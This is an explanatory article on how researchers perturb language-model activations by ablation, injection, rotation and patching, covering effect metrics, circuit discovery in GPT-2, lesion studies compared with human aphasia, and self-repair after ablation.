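# Perturbing a language model's internals by ablation, injection and rotation, and what the responses show

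## What it means to perturb a model's internals

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and scores every token (a word or word fragment in its vocabulary) that could come next. Its behaviour depends on billions or even trillions of numbers called weights, which engineers don't choose by hand but adjust through an automatic training process. Researchers can inspect every weight, and every intermediate value (or activation) that the model computes from a given text, and still be unable to explain how it produced its answer.

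A perturbation, or intervention, changes an internal value while a language model runs, leaving the weights and input text unchanged. Researchers then compare the response with that of the unperturbed model. Ablation replaces a component's output with a value meant to carry no information about the current input, or removes one direction from the model's state. Injection adds a direction associated with some concept. Rotation turns the state vector without changing its length. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* likens editing the weights to brain surgery, whereas editing an activation changes a component's response only temporarily.

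### From tokens to next-token scores

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first looks up a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, for each input token. That vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole computation in terms of this stream.

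Each layer has two blocks. The attention block contains a number of attention heads, and these are the only parts that move information between tokens. At the current token, a head computes a weight for that position and for each earlier one, with the weights summing to 1. It multiplies the vector at each position by a learned matrix, takes the weighted sum, and adds the result to the current token's stream. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time: it multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the outcome back. For a stream h entering a layer, the two steps are

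u = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h_next = u + FeedForward(Norm(u))

where the attention step also takes in the streams of earlier positions. Norm stands for normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size before a block reads it. The older version subtracts the mean of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. The version in Llama 2 and many later models only divides by the root mean square. Either way the blocks receive the direction of the stream and very little of its length. The stream itself keeps its length, which tends to grow from layer to layer, so a push that is large at an early layer may be slight at a late one.

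After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

Each attention head and feed-forward block adds its output to the residual stream, so the final stream is the sum of the starting vector and all these outputs. If the last normalisation factor is held fixed, one can calculate each part's share of a logit separately, and this share is called the part's direct effect. A head also has indirect effects, because later heads and feed-forward blocks take its output as part of their input. To measure these, one has to change the head's output and run the rest of the model again.

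### The general form of a perturbation

A definition that covers all three kinds of change comes from a paper on adapting models to new tasks, *ReFT* (2024). An intervention there has three components: a function g, a set of token positions and a layer. The model runs normally up to the chosen layer. At the chosen positions the experimenter replaces the stream h with g(h),

h ← g(h)

and leaves the other positions alone. The later layers then run on the altered state with their usual weights. Through the attention heads above the chosen layer the change can spread to later tokens, though never to earlier ones.

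What distinguishes the operations is the choice of g. Let d be a direction of length 1.

- **Ablation of a direction:** g(h) = h − (d·h)d. The product d·h measures how far h extends along d, and the formula subtracts exactly that much.
- **Ablation of a head:** g(h) = h − a + c, applied just after the attention block, where a is what the head added on this input and c is the stand-in value.
- **Injection:** g(h) = h + αv, where v is the concept direction and α the strength.
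- **Rotation:** g(h) = h − p + Rp, where p is the part of h that lies in a chosen plane and R turns it through an angle.

In a stream with only two coordinates, let the state be h = (3, 4), of length 5, and the direction be d = (1, 0). Ablating d gives (0, 4), of length 4. Injecting d at strength 2 gives (5, 4), of length about 6.4. A quarter turn gives (−4, 3), still of length 5. If the next block responds only to the state's direction, the ablation amounts to a turn of about 37 degrees away from d, which leaves the state at a right angle to it, and the injection amounts to a turn of about 14 degrees towards d. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) generalises this. Once the length of the state is fixed, directional ablation is a rotation to 90 degrees from the direction, and addition is a rotation that always stays below 180 degrees.

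Some published rotations turn the state to a set angle rather than by a set amount. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) points out that every input then ends up at the same angle in the plane, whatever its content.

The formula for g doesn't specify which token positions to change, or when. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, add the same vector at every position of the prompt. Others intervene only at the last token, or keep intervening while the model writes its answer. The same g can also have different effects in different places. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the effect of a fixed vector depends on the state it is added to and on the computation that follows.

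### The clean run and the measures of response

A perturbed output means little by itself. The comparison is with the clean run, in which the same model processes the same input with no perturbation. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write the effect of an internal value z on some measure m of the output as

effect = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

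Here x is the input, z₁ is the value of z in the clean run, and z₂ is the value the experimenter imposes. The "do" means that someone set the value from outside.

The code that carries out a perturbation can itself alter the computation, for instance through rounding, so it helps to check the code first. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a model that handles both images and text, confirmed before any analysis that an injection at strength zero gave logits bit-for-bit identical to those of the model without the extra code.

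The metric m can be the logit difference, KL divergence or accuracy. A common test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports an average of about 3.5 on sentences of this type. A difference of 3.5 makes the right name e^3.5, or roughly 33, times as probable as the wrong one. KL divergence compares the whole clean and perturbed distributions. It is the sum, over all tokens, of the clean probability times the natural logarithm of the ratio of clean to perturbed probability. It is measured in nats and is zero when the distributions are identical. Accuracy is how often the right answer ranks first.

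For an invented vocabulary of three tokens, the measures work out as follows.

| Run | Logits: Mary, John, the | Probability of "Mary" | Logit difference | KL divergence from clean run | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.5, 0, 1 | 0.90 | 3.5 | 0 | Mary |
| Perturbation A | 1.5, 0, 1 | 0.55 | 1.5 | 0.30 | Mary |
| Perturbation B | 3.5, 0, 4 | 0.37 | 3.5 | 0.66 | the |

Perturbation A lowers the logit of "Mary" by 2, but accuracy doesn't change. Perturbation B promotes an unrelated word, which more than doubles KL divergence but leaves the logit difference between the names unchanged. Changes in probability depend on the baseline. Losing 2 logits lowered the probability of "Mary" by 35 percentage points here, but would have lowered it by less than one point if its logit had started at 8. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the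 example of a 2-logit gain that raises a probability by 1 or 40 percentage points, depending on the baseline. They recommend computing several measures and trust the logit difference most when these disagree.

The logit difference can also mislead. Damage that pushes all scores towards equality will raise it whenever the wrong answer was ahead. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied a small model, Pythia 160M, early in training, when it still scored the repeated name higher than the right one. The mean logit difference was −0.753, and the right name scored higher on only 32 percent of prompts. When they replaced the stream at the second mention of the repeated name with a random vector of equal length, the mean rose to +0.167, so by this measure noise improved the answer. In the fully trained model, the same operation lowered the mean from +3.790 to −0.336. For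 later experiments they added a stricter measure, which also requires the right name to gain on an unrelated third name.

Longer answers need a different scoring method. Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every injection strength, and had a second language model label whether the concept was present in each completion. The share of positive labels is easy to interpret but coarse, because the probability of concept words can rise substantially before any of them appears in a sample. They also measured how well the perturbed model predicted a million tokens of ordinary web text, to check for general damage.

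### Information that is present and information that is used

Probing is a less laborious way than intervening to look for a concept inside a model. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some property of the input from the model's internal state. If a probe can distinguish true statements from false ones using the state at layer 20, then that state contains information about truth, unless the probe scored well by memorising individual words. Researchers check for memorisation by giving words random labels and seeing whether the probe still succeeds.

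Even a sound probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. Elazar and colleagues tested this in 2021 by removing the directions that a probe had found and measuring the change in the model's performance. They found that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily indicate how much the property matters to the task. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) cites their experiment for this distinction between information that is present in a model and information that the model uses.

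In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the features a truth probe relies on with those that affect the model's answers. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual questions deceptively with "True" or "False". They then split the model's state into features with a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites a state as a sum of many directions, few of them active at once. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's True-minus-False logit difference was to each. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13 and 27 percent of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. Yet removing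 the probe-only features changed the probe's own output far more.

The comparison favours the shared features because the researchers picked them partly for their influence on the output they later measured. When they ranked features on half of the data and tested on the other half, shared features still had the higher figure, 12.2 percent against 8.5 percent for probe-only features, but the gap was smaller than in the headline results.

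*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions between what a probe can read and what affects the answer, in a vision transformer that counts objects in images. In the middle layers, the states of object patches influenced the answer although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, a probe read the count accurately from the same patches, but changing them had no effect, plausibly because attention no longer carried anything from them to the position that produces the answer. Searching with a probe alone would have pointed to the wrong layers.

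These experiments test for causes in the interventionist sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and manipulability* (2008) describes a family of theories in which causes are means of manipulating effects, and connects them with the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. On this view, an internal state is a cause of the output if changing the state from outside would change the output. Models suit such tests unusually well because the experimenter can repeat a run exactly, alter one value and know that everything computed before it is the same. Concluding that a part of the model does a particular job, and not only that its state affects the output, requires a separate argument.

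Neuroscientists faced the same problem earlier, because an experimenter can decode which non-face object a person is looking at from activity in face-selective brain regions, but this does not establish that the brain uses those regions to recognise houses or chairs. Lesions, which remove tissue, and electrical stimulation, which adds activity, test such claims much as ablation and injection do in a model. *Representation with a capital 'R'*, by Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, reserves the capital letter for information that a system uses. In the paper's demonstration, two statistical mappings from an image-recognition network to a human face area predicted brain responses about equally well. Prince and colleagues then silenced the 1 percent of network units that mattered most to each mapping. The two resulting patterns of recognition deficits across 1,000 categories correlated at only 0.149.

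### What "ablate" and "patch" can refer to

The terms for these operations vary. Ablating a head can mean replacing its output with zeros, with its average over a dataset, or with its output on another prompt. The last of these is also a form of patching, which means replacing an internal value with the one it took in another run. Heimersheim and Nanda list interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for patching, and advise against "causal tracing" because it also refers to a specific procedure that uses random noise. Copying a value from a run on an intact prompt into a run on an altered one tests whether that value is enough to restore the answer, while copying in the opposite direction tests whether the answer depends on it. Outside interpretability, "ablation" can also mean a cut-down version of a method, as it does in *ReFT*.

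The method of perturbation affects results. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) searched GPT-2 small for the heads behind the Mary-and-John task, altering the prompt either by swapping a name or by adding random noise to the name's starting vector. The two methods identified different sets of heads, even with the same measure.

A usable report of a perturbation states which value the experimenter replaced, at which layer and positions, and with what. Dahiya and Blondin used three replacements that are easy to confuse. They replaced the residual stream at the repeated name with the state from a prompt that had a different name there and, separately, with a random vector of equal length. For a selected set of attention heads, they replaced each head's output with its average over many prompts in which no name was repeated. They avoided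 using a state from another prompt here because it could introduce a new name, which might itself account for any improvement. Using the averages raised the logit difference in the early Pythia 160M model by 0.804.

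## Ablating a head or a direction

Ablating an attention head replaces its output with another value, which later layers receive as part of their input. The measured effect therefore combines the loss of the head's output with the effect of the replacement. Four kinds of replacement are common, and they can lead to very different conclusions about the same head.

### Four stand-ins for a head's output

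*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) introduced an alternative to zero, mean and resample ablation. It replaces the ablated component's value with a constant vector, optimised to keep the model's predictions as close as possible, on average, to those of the clean run.

Suppose a model has to continue "The key to the cabinets" with "is" rather than "are". One head adds 3.0 to the logit difference on this prompt and 2.0 on average over the dataset. The last column of the table shows how much the head's direct contribution falls, with the final normalisation factor held fixed.

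| Ablation | Stand-in | Question it answers | Fall in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | The zero vector | What happens if the head adds nothing? | 3.0 |
| Mean | The head's average output over a dataset | How much depends on what sets this input apart from the rest of the dataset? | 1.0 |
| Resample | The head's output on a random other input | What happens if the head responds as though to a different input? | 1.0 on average, but different for each draw |
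| Optimal | A constant fitted to minimise the damage | How well can the model do with no information from this head about the input? | Depends on the fitted constant |

The gap of 2.0 between zero and mean ablation is the head's contribution on an average prompt, which mean ablation leaves in place. It may be a constant bias towards "is" that the rest of the model offsets, or it may be an artefact of the dataset. If most of the prompts have singular subjects, the head's average output encodes "singular", and mean ablation fails to remove that information. With equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, the average contribution might be close to 0, and mean ablation would then remove nearly all of the 3.0. A mean-ablation result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which prompts went into the average.

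Resampling from a prompt where the head adds 0.5 lowers its contribution by 2.5, while resampling from one where it adds 3.5 raises it by 0.5. Over many draws, the contribution falls by 1.0 on average, as it does under mean ablation. The two methods match only in their average direct effect. Later layers are nonlinear, so their average response to many replacement outputs generally differs from their response to the mean of those outputs.

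Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing a head's output can hurt the model's performance. Deletion removes information about the input that later layers would have used. Spoofing inserts wrong information. The replacement value may make later layers process the input as if it were a different one, or it may conflict with other heads' outputs and produce a combination that never arose in training. Researchers studying how much a head matters usually want to measure deletion alone.

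Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all remove all the information the head carries about the particular input, because none of the replacement values depends on that input. If one method does more damage than another, the extra damage must therefore come from spoofing. Li and Janson prove that the optimal constant does the least damage of any replacement that is independent of the input. The expected loss under a random replacement is an average of the losses under particular constants, so it can't be lower than the lowest of those losses.

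They then measured the difference in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on the Mary-and-John task. For the median attention head or feed-forward block, optimal ablation produced 11.1 percent as much loss as zero ablation, 17.7 percent as much as resampling and 33.0 percent as much as mean ablation. By this measure, most of the damage that researchers had attributed to missing information came from the replacement values.

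There is no formula for the best constant, so finding it takes a small training run. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the head's mean output and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the validation loss hasn't improved for 150 steps. Optimal ablation will rate a head as unimportant if the head does the same useful thing on every prompt, because the fitted constant can contain any information that holds across the whole task, though none about the individual prompt.

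### Patching from another run

Resample ablation is one case of patching, which copies an internal value from one run into the same place in another:

a(x) ← a(x′)

Here x is the input under study, x′ is the donor input, and a can be a head's output, a whole residual-stream state or some smaller piece. Drawing the donor at random is called resample ablation. More often, researchers choose a donor that matches x in everything except the property of interest, such as the same sentence with different names. The patched value is then consistent with the rest of the computation in grammar and word positions, which limits spoofing. Li and Janson point out that this value also depends on x, so it can leak information that an ablation is supposed to remove. Matched pairs are also hard to construct for behaviour less structured than completing a template.

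Dahiya and Blondin used patches of different sizes on the early Pythia 160M model. Replacing the whole state at the repeated name with one from a donor sentence raised the mean logit difference to +0.200, barely higher than the random vector had raised it. Disrupting the state accounts for the change, and the donor's content hardly mattered.

Dahiya and Blondin learned more from a narrower patch. In a selected set of heads, they replaced only the value vectors (the content that a head copies from each position) at the first mention of the repeated name, taking the new vectors from a donor with the other name in that place. The heads' contribution shifted away from the original name and towards the substitute, and the correct name's lead over its nearest rival rose by 0.972. If these heads had raised the repeated name's score for a reason unrelated to its identity, their contribution would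 not have shifted towards the substitute.

### Removing one direction

A head's output can carry several kinds of information at once, and the residual stream carries many more. Directional ablation removes only the part of a state that lies along a chosen direction. For a vector v of length 1,

h′ = h − (h·v)v

Suppose the direction v = (0.6, 0.8) represents sentiment and a favourable film review produces the state (2, 1). The state's component along v is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so ablating v subtracts 2v = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). A hostile review produces the state (−0.4, −2.2), whose component along v is −2. Subtracting −2v also leaves (0.8, −0.6). The two states differed only along v, so ablation makes them identical, and later layers can't use the state at that position to tell the reviews apart.

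Setting the component to zero has the same drawback as zero ablation of a head. If the component ranges from 5 to 9 on ordinary text, zero is itself an unusual value. A mean version puts back the average component m:

h′ = h − (h·v)v + mv

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia models. One of their five methods takes the difference between the average state at positive adjectives such as "incredible" and the average state at negative ones such as "horrible". In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five methods' directions had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with one another (1 means identical) and at most 0.024 with a random direction.

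They then ablated the direction while a model classified one-sentence film reviews, and the model lost 76 percent of its above-chance accuracy. A loss of that size would take a model that always chose correctly between two labels down to 62 percent accuracy. Ablating the direction only at commas removed 36 percent of the above-chance accuracy. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model must have collected sentiment from earlier words and stored it there. A search confined to emotional words would have missed this.

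Directional patching replaces the component along v with its value from another run instead of removing it. Tigges and colleagues swapped the sentiment component at a single layer of Pythia 1.4B between pairs of reviews with opposite labels. Patching along the best direction reversed the model's answer in 53.5 percent of cases, compared with 17.4 percent for the difference of averages and 0.6 percent for a random direction. They had trained the best direction to maximise the effect of patching on made-up reviews, which may explain much of its lead. The gap between the first two directions also means that similarity between directions is a poor guide to their causal effects, since these two had a cosine similarity of 0.87 in GPT-2 small.

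Newer models show a similar result for grammatical number. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looked for directions along which the states vary a lot and to which the choice of verb is also sensitive. In each of six models, from GPT-2 small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, removing just one such direction impaired subject-verb agreement. Reversing its sign made the models favour plural verbs after singular subjects and vice versa.

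Schiffman also distinguishes a set of directions that is sufficient for a task (the model still performs when he removes everything else) from one that is necessary (performance falls to chance when he removes it). He trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 53 and kept training them long after they had mastered the task. The number of sufficient directions stayed about the same, but he had to remove many more to reduce the models to chance, because training had spread the same calculation over many redundant copies. An ablation that leaves performance intact may therefore have removed a working copy of the mechanism.

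The amount removed does not predict the size of the effect. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that ablating eight directions removed at most 1 percent of the length of a model's hidden state but lowered accuracy on subject-verb agreement from 0.781 to 0.500. On a task that requires a later year than the one in the prompt, the same kind of ablation lowered accuracy less, from 0.601 to 0.497, although accuracy started lower and had less room to fall.

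### From pruned heads to a circuit

Researchers first ablated attention heads on a large scale in 2019, partly to make models smaller. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) multiplied each head's output by 1 to keep it or 0 to remove it, which is zero ablation. They tested an English-to-French translation model whose encoder, the half that reads the source sentence, had 96 heads. Removing one head at a time changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount for only 8 of them, and removing 4 of those 8 improved it.

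Michel and colleagues also removed heads cumulatively, in an order set by how sensitive the loss was to each switch, because single ablations can't show how many heads a model could lose together. The translation model lost about 20 percent of its heads without noticeable harm, and BERT, a model for classifying text, lost about 40 percent. Beyond that, performance dropped sharply. Some layers also needed more than one head. When the last layer connecting the source sentence to the translation kept only its best head, BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, fell by 13.56 points from 36.05.

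In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita, Talbot and colleagues used a method that learns which heads to switch off. Removing 38 of 48 encoder heads from an English-to-Russian model lowered its score by 0.15 BLEU, and the heads with recognisable linguistic roles were removed last. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) later offered a theoretical account. In its simplified attention model, a network with H heads and F hidden features to detect can lose about H − F heads, leaving roughly one per feature.

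Pruning showed which heads a model could do without, but not what the remaining ones did. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain from start to finish how GPT-2 small performs the Mary-and-John task. They proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads, where a circuit is a subset of the model's parts that together perform a task. Some of these heads detect that a name has occurred before. Others use this signal to steer attention away from the repeated name. A last group, the name movers, attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output.

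Wang and colleagues used mean ablation rather than zero ablation because later parts of the model might rely on a head's average output, and because zero ablation gave noisy results. Ordinary sentences of this type all repeat one name, and averaging over them would have preserved that information. So they averaged over sentences with three different names, separately for each sentence template, which removed the repetition but kept the grammar.

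"Interpretability in the Wild" used path patching to find the heads that affect the output directly. This method replaces a head's output only along chosen routes, such as the direct one to the logits, while other heads still receive the original. The paper then tested the finished circuit by ablating every head outside it. The mean logit difference fell by 0.46, from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit alone retained 87 percent of the full model's performance.

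A harder test was to remove the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and see whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the heads were chosen at random. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal made the two differ by up to 3.09 in logit difference, so the circuit was incomplete. The researchers had already been surprised to find that ablating all the name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5 percent, because other heads took over the copying, an instance of self-repair.

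The explanation correctly predicted that the model would make errors when both names were repeated, because it could no longer use repetition to rule one out. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, the share of prompts on which the model favoured the wrong name rose from 0.7 to 23.4 percent. When the inserted sentence used the other name, the share was 0.4 percent, so the extra length didn't cause the errors.

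How good the circuit looks depends on the values that replace the ablated heads' outputs. Li and Janson searched automatically for circuits that performed the task better than the one Wang and colleagues had assembled by hand. When they used optimal ablation on everything outside the circuit, the best circuit of equal size had only 29 percent less loss than the hand-built one. With other replacement values, they found smaller circuits with 84 to 85 percent less loss. The hand-built circuit may therefore have looked poor mainly because it was receiving misleading values from the ablated heads.

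More recent work has extended the method to other tasks and to models still in training. Dahiya and Blondin traced the head that most lowers the repeated name's score in the finished Pythia 160M model. Early in training, it put less than 1 percent of its attention on the repeated mention. Copying the corresponding head's final weights into early versions of three Pythia models produced 35 to 68 percent of the improvement that each model made by the end of training. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes an agreement circuit in Pythia 1B in which a single attention head, in layer 13, carries grammatical number from the subject to the position where the model predicts the verb. Mean ablation helped rule out other candidates. Ablating what the heads at the subject take from the subject's own position lowered the lead of the right verb form only from 3.48 to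 3.43.

### Lesions in models and brains

Since the nineteenth century, neurologists have inferred the functions of brain regions from the effects of damage. Several groups have recently applied this method to language models, testing whether damage to different parts produces different deficits.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed the procedure neuroscientists use to locate the language areas of an individual brain. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and recorded the activity of every unit. A unit is one coordinate of the residual stream after one layer, so an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per layer has 131,072 units. The units whose activity was most reliably higher for sentences than for non-words counted as language-selective.

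Researchers ablated the most language-selective units in ten models and, for comparison, equal numbers chosen at random from the rest. Removing the most selective 0.125 percent of units caused a large drop in scores on three sets of language tests (an effect size of 0.8 standard deviations), while removing as many random units had little effect (0.1). With 1 percent of its units removed, Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" when the units were language-selective and "jumps over the lazy dog" when they were random.

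This is good evidence that a small set of units matters far more to language than most others, but weaker evidence that the set is specialised for language. Ablating equal numbers of units need not perturb the model equally, and a unit that is vital to everything would also pass the test. Stronger evidence of specialisation would be that other abilities survive the ablation. People with damage confined to the language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about what others believe. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that their models show no such separation, because a model without its language units can't process the question and so fails at any task posed in words.

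They also looked for units specialised in demanding reasoning, by comparing hard and easy arithmetic, and in social reasoning, by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. In three of ten models, ablating the demanding-reasoning units did more harm on harder mathematics questions, as expected. Four models showed the expected pattern for social reasoning. The models had at most 13 billion parameters and the researchers used only one test for each ability, so these networks may exist in other models, or finding them may require better stimuli.

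Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, compared kinds of damage instead of looking for one language network. Aphasia is a loss of language ability after brain damage, and clinicians distinguish its types by their symptoms. Roll and colleagues set a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the weights in one matrix to zero, layer by layer, for four attention matrices and three feed-forward matrices in five models of about a billion parameters. This changes weights rather than activations, but zeroing a whole attention output matrix has the same effect as zero-ablating all of that layer's heads. The damaged models then answered 20 prompts from a clinical test adapted to text, and another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked each answer for 21 symptoms.

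Answers showed at least one symptom about as often after damage to feed-forward blocks (59.4 percent) as after damage to attention blocks (56.8 percent), but the mix of symptoms differed more. Feed-forward damage led more often to vague content, stock phrases and drifting off topic, and in one case it reduced a model to repeating "the". Attention damage produced a larger share of disfluency and sound-like errors, although sound-like errors were very rare in both cases.

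The overall distance between the two symptom profiles was 3.73 percentage points (95 percent interval 2.45 to 5.66), and it rose to 8.05 points when the researchers deleted whole matrices. The distance persisted when they matched lesions by how far each moved the next-token distribution, so stronger damage on one side doesn't fully explain it. The difference is still modest. In a smaller check on one model, attention and feed-forward lesions differed by 17.3 points, but lesions to the same matrix with different random choices of weights differed by 13.5 points.

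Roll and colleagues also replaced the weights with their average instead of zero, and got similar results. The average weight in a matrix is close to zero, so the two replacements were nearly the same operation. The similar results are therefore little help in choosing between zero and mean ablation of a head, because a head's average output can be large.

The comparison with people was evidence against the idea that damaged models develop human aphasias. Roll and colleagues used the same scale to score 6,000 speech samples from an archive of people with and without aphasia. The meaning was unclear in 45.2 percent of the human samples and 14.4 percent of the models' answers. Difficulty in finding words appeared in 22.2 percent of the human samples and 0.3 percent of the answers. Repetitive loops were more common in the models, at 43.4 percent against 10.9 percent, partly because the researchers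 had the models always choose the most probable next token. Human symptoms also come in clusters. In a subset that speech-language specialists scored, 50 of 306 human samples fitted a classical syndrome, and none of 255 model answers did. The effects of some lesions resembled one type of aphasia more than another, as earlier studies had reported, but the resemblance was small compared with these differences.

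Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, reached a more favourable conclusion with a less direct method. They took a 13-billion-parameter image-and-text model and multiplied some of the weights in one layer by random factors, varying the layer, the share of weights and the strength of the noise. The model then named pictures and completed sentences from tests that stroke patients had also taken. In a database of 410 patients, 214 had usable data for naming and 184 for sentence completion. The researchers used these data to fit equations that predict the damage in each of 24 brain regions from a patient's mix of errors.

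They fed the damaged model's errors into the same equations to get an imaginary brain lesion for each noise setting. They compared each imaginary lesion with the average real lesion of the five patients whose errors were most similar, and with the averages of random groups of five. The similar patients gave the better match in 67.1 percent of 1,987 settings for naming and 68.3 percent of 2,228 for sentence completion, against about half expected by chance. The mean gain in correlation was only 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentence completion.

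Much of this agreement could arise regardless of the model's internals. The equations describe how errors relate to lesions in these same patients, so any mixture of errors that resembles some patients' errors will tend to yield a lesion that resembles theirs, even if a random number generator produced the errors. Fridriksson and colleagues raise a related doubt about their other main result, that errors of meaning and errors of sound pointed to different brain pathways. They say this division may come from the human data to which they fitted the equations. They propose running the comparison in reverse, to see whether patients with different deficits correspond consistently to damage in different layers. Two of them own stakes in companies that hold patents on the method.

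Studies also differ on which layers are most sensitive to damage. Fridriksson and colleagues found that the first five layers were robust and that errors of meaning peaked when they disturbed layers 8 to 20 of 40. Roll and colleagues found that early layers were the most critical and that damage to the last 30 percent of layers caused almost no symptoms. The two groups used models of different sizes and damaged them in different ways, and Roll and colleagues detected no symptoms from single-layer lesions in a 7-billion-parameter model. But both groups found that errors of sound were much rarer in models than in patients. Fridriksson and colleagues' explanation is that people assemble words from speech sounds, a step that a stroke can disrupt, whereas a language model selects whole words or word fragments and has no such step to damage.

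## Compensation by other parts after an ablation

Ablating an attention head can leave a model's output almost unchanged even when the head was contributing to it, because later parts receive a different input and may change their own contributions. Wang and colleagues came across this when they ablated the name movers in GPT-2 small. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the compensation as

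self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Self-repair is Δlogit − ΔDE, where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit from the clean run to the ablated run, and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. Suppose an ablation removes all of a head's direct effect of 2.0, so ΔDE = −2.0. If the logit falls by only 0.5, self-repair is −0.5 − (−2.0) = 1.5, and other parts have made up for three quarters of the removed effect. If the logit falls by 2.6 instead, self-repair is −0.6. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage, because the later parts have lowered the logit further.

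The formula covers direct effects only, so it is of little use for heads that matter just because later heads read their output.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and recorded each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top token. They then resample-ablated one whole attention or feed-forward layer at a time, using outputs from 15 other prompts, and remeasured the later layers' direct effects.

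*The Hydra Effect* found that, for most layers and prompts, ablating a layer lowered the top token's logit by less than the layer's direct effect. The researchers had expected a drop at least as large as the direct effect, since an ablation could also disrupt the layers above. In their worked examples, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the top token after they ablated an earlier attention layer, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. They named the effect after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

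Many late feed-forward layers normally push the top token's logit down, and they compensated by pushing it down less when the attention layer promoting that token was ablated. For ablations in the middle of the network, the attention and feed-forward responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. The feed-forward share of the response grew with depth and was almost all of it by layer 23 of 32.

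Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout causes this compensation, because it randomly switches off units during training and so might teach a network to tolerate missing parts. Chinchilla also compensates, though its developers trained it without dropout, so dropout can't be a necessary cause. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training might sometimes break parts of a network by accident and so favour networks that still work without them.

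### Repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads instead of whole layers, and used general training text instead of one task. They tested models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families, and averaged each head's results over the 2 percent of tokens where its direct effect was largest. For many heads in the later layers, ablation triggered self-repair, but it was usually incomplete. The amount ranged from almost none on some tokens to more than the head's direct effect on others, so that removing a head that supported the correct token raised that token's logit.

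Some repair appeared even for heads in the last layer of Pythia 1B, which have no attention or feed-forward block after them. The only remaining step is the final normalisation, which divides the stream by a scale S. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the new scale S′ is smaller and every surviving contribution grows:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

If a correct token has a logit of 15, a head's direct effect of 0.5 disappears, and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2 percent change in scale therefore makes up 0.29 of the lost 0.5. On average, normalisation made up about 30 percent of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat this as a rough figure because they had to cap the share on each token between 0 and 100 percent to keep extreme values from dominating the average.

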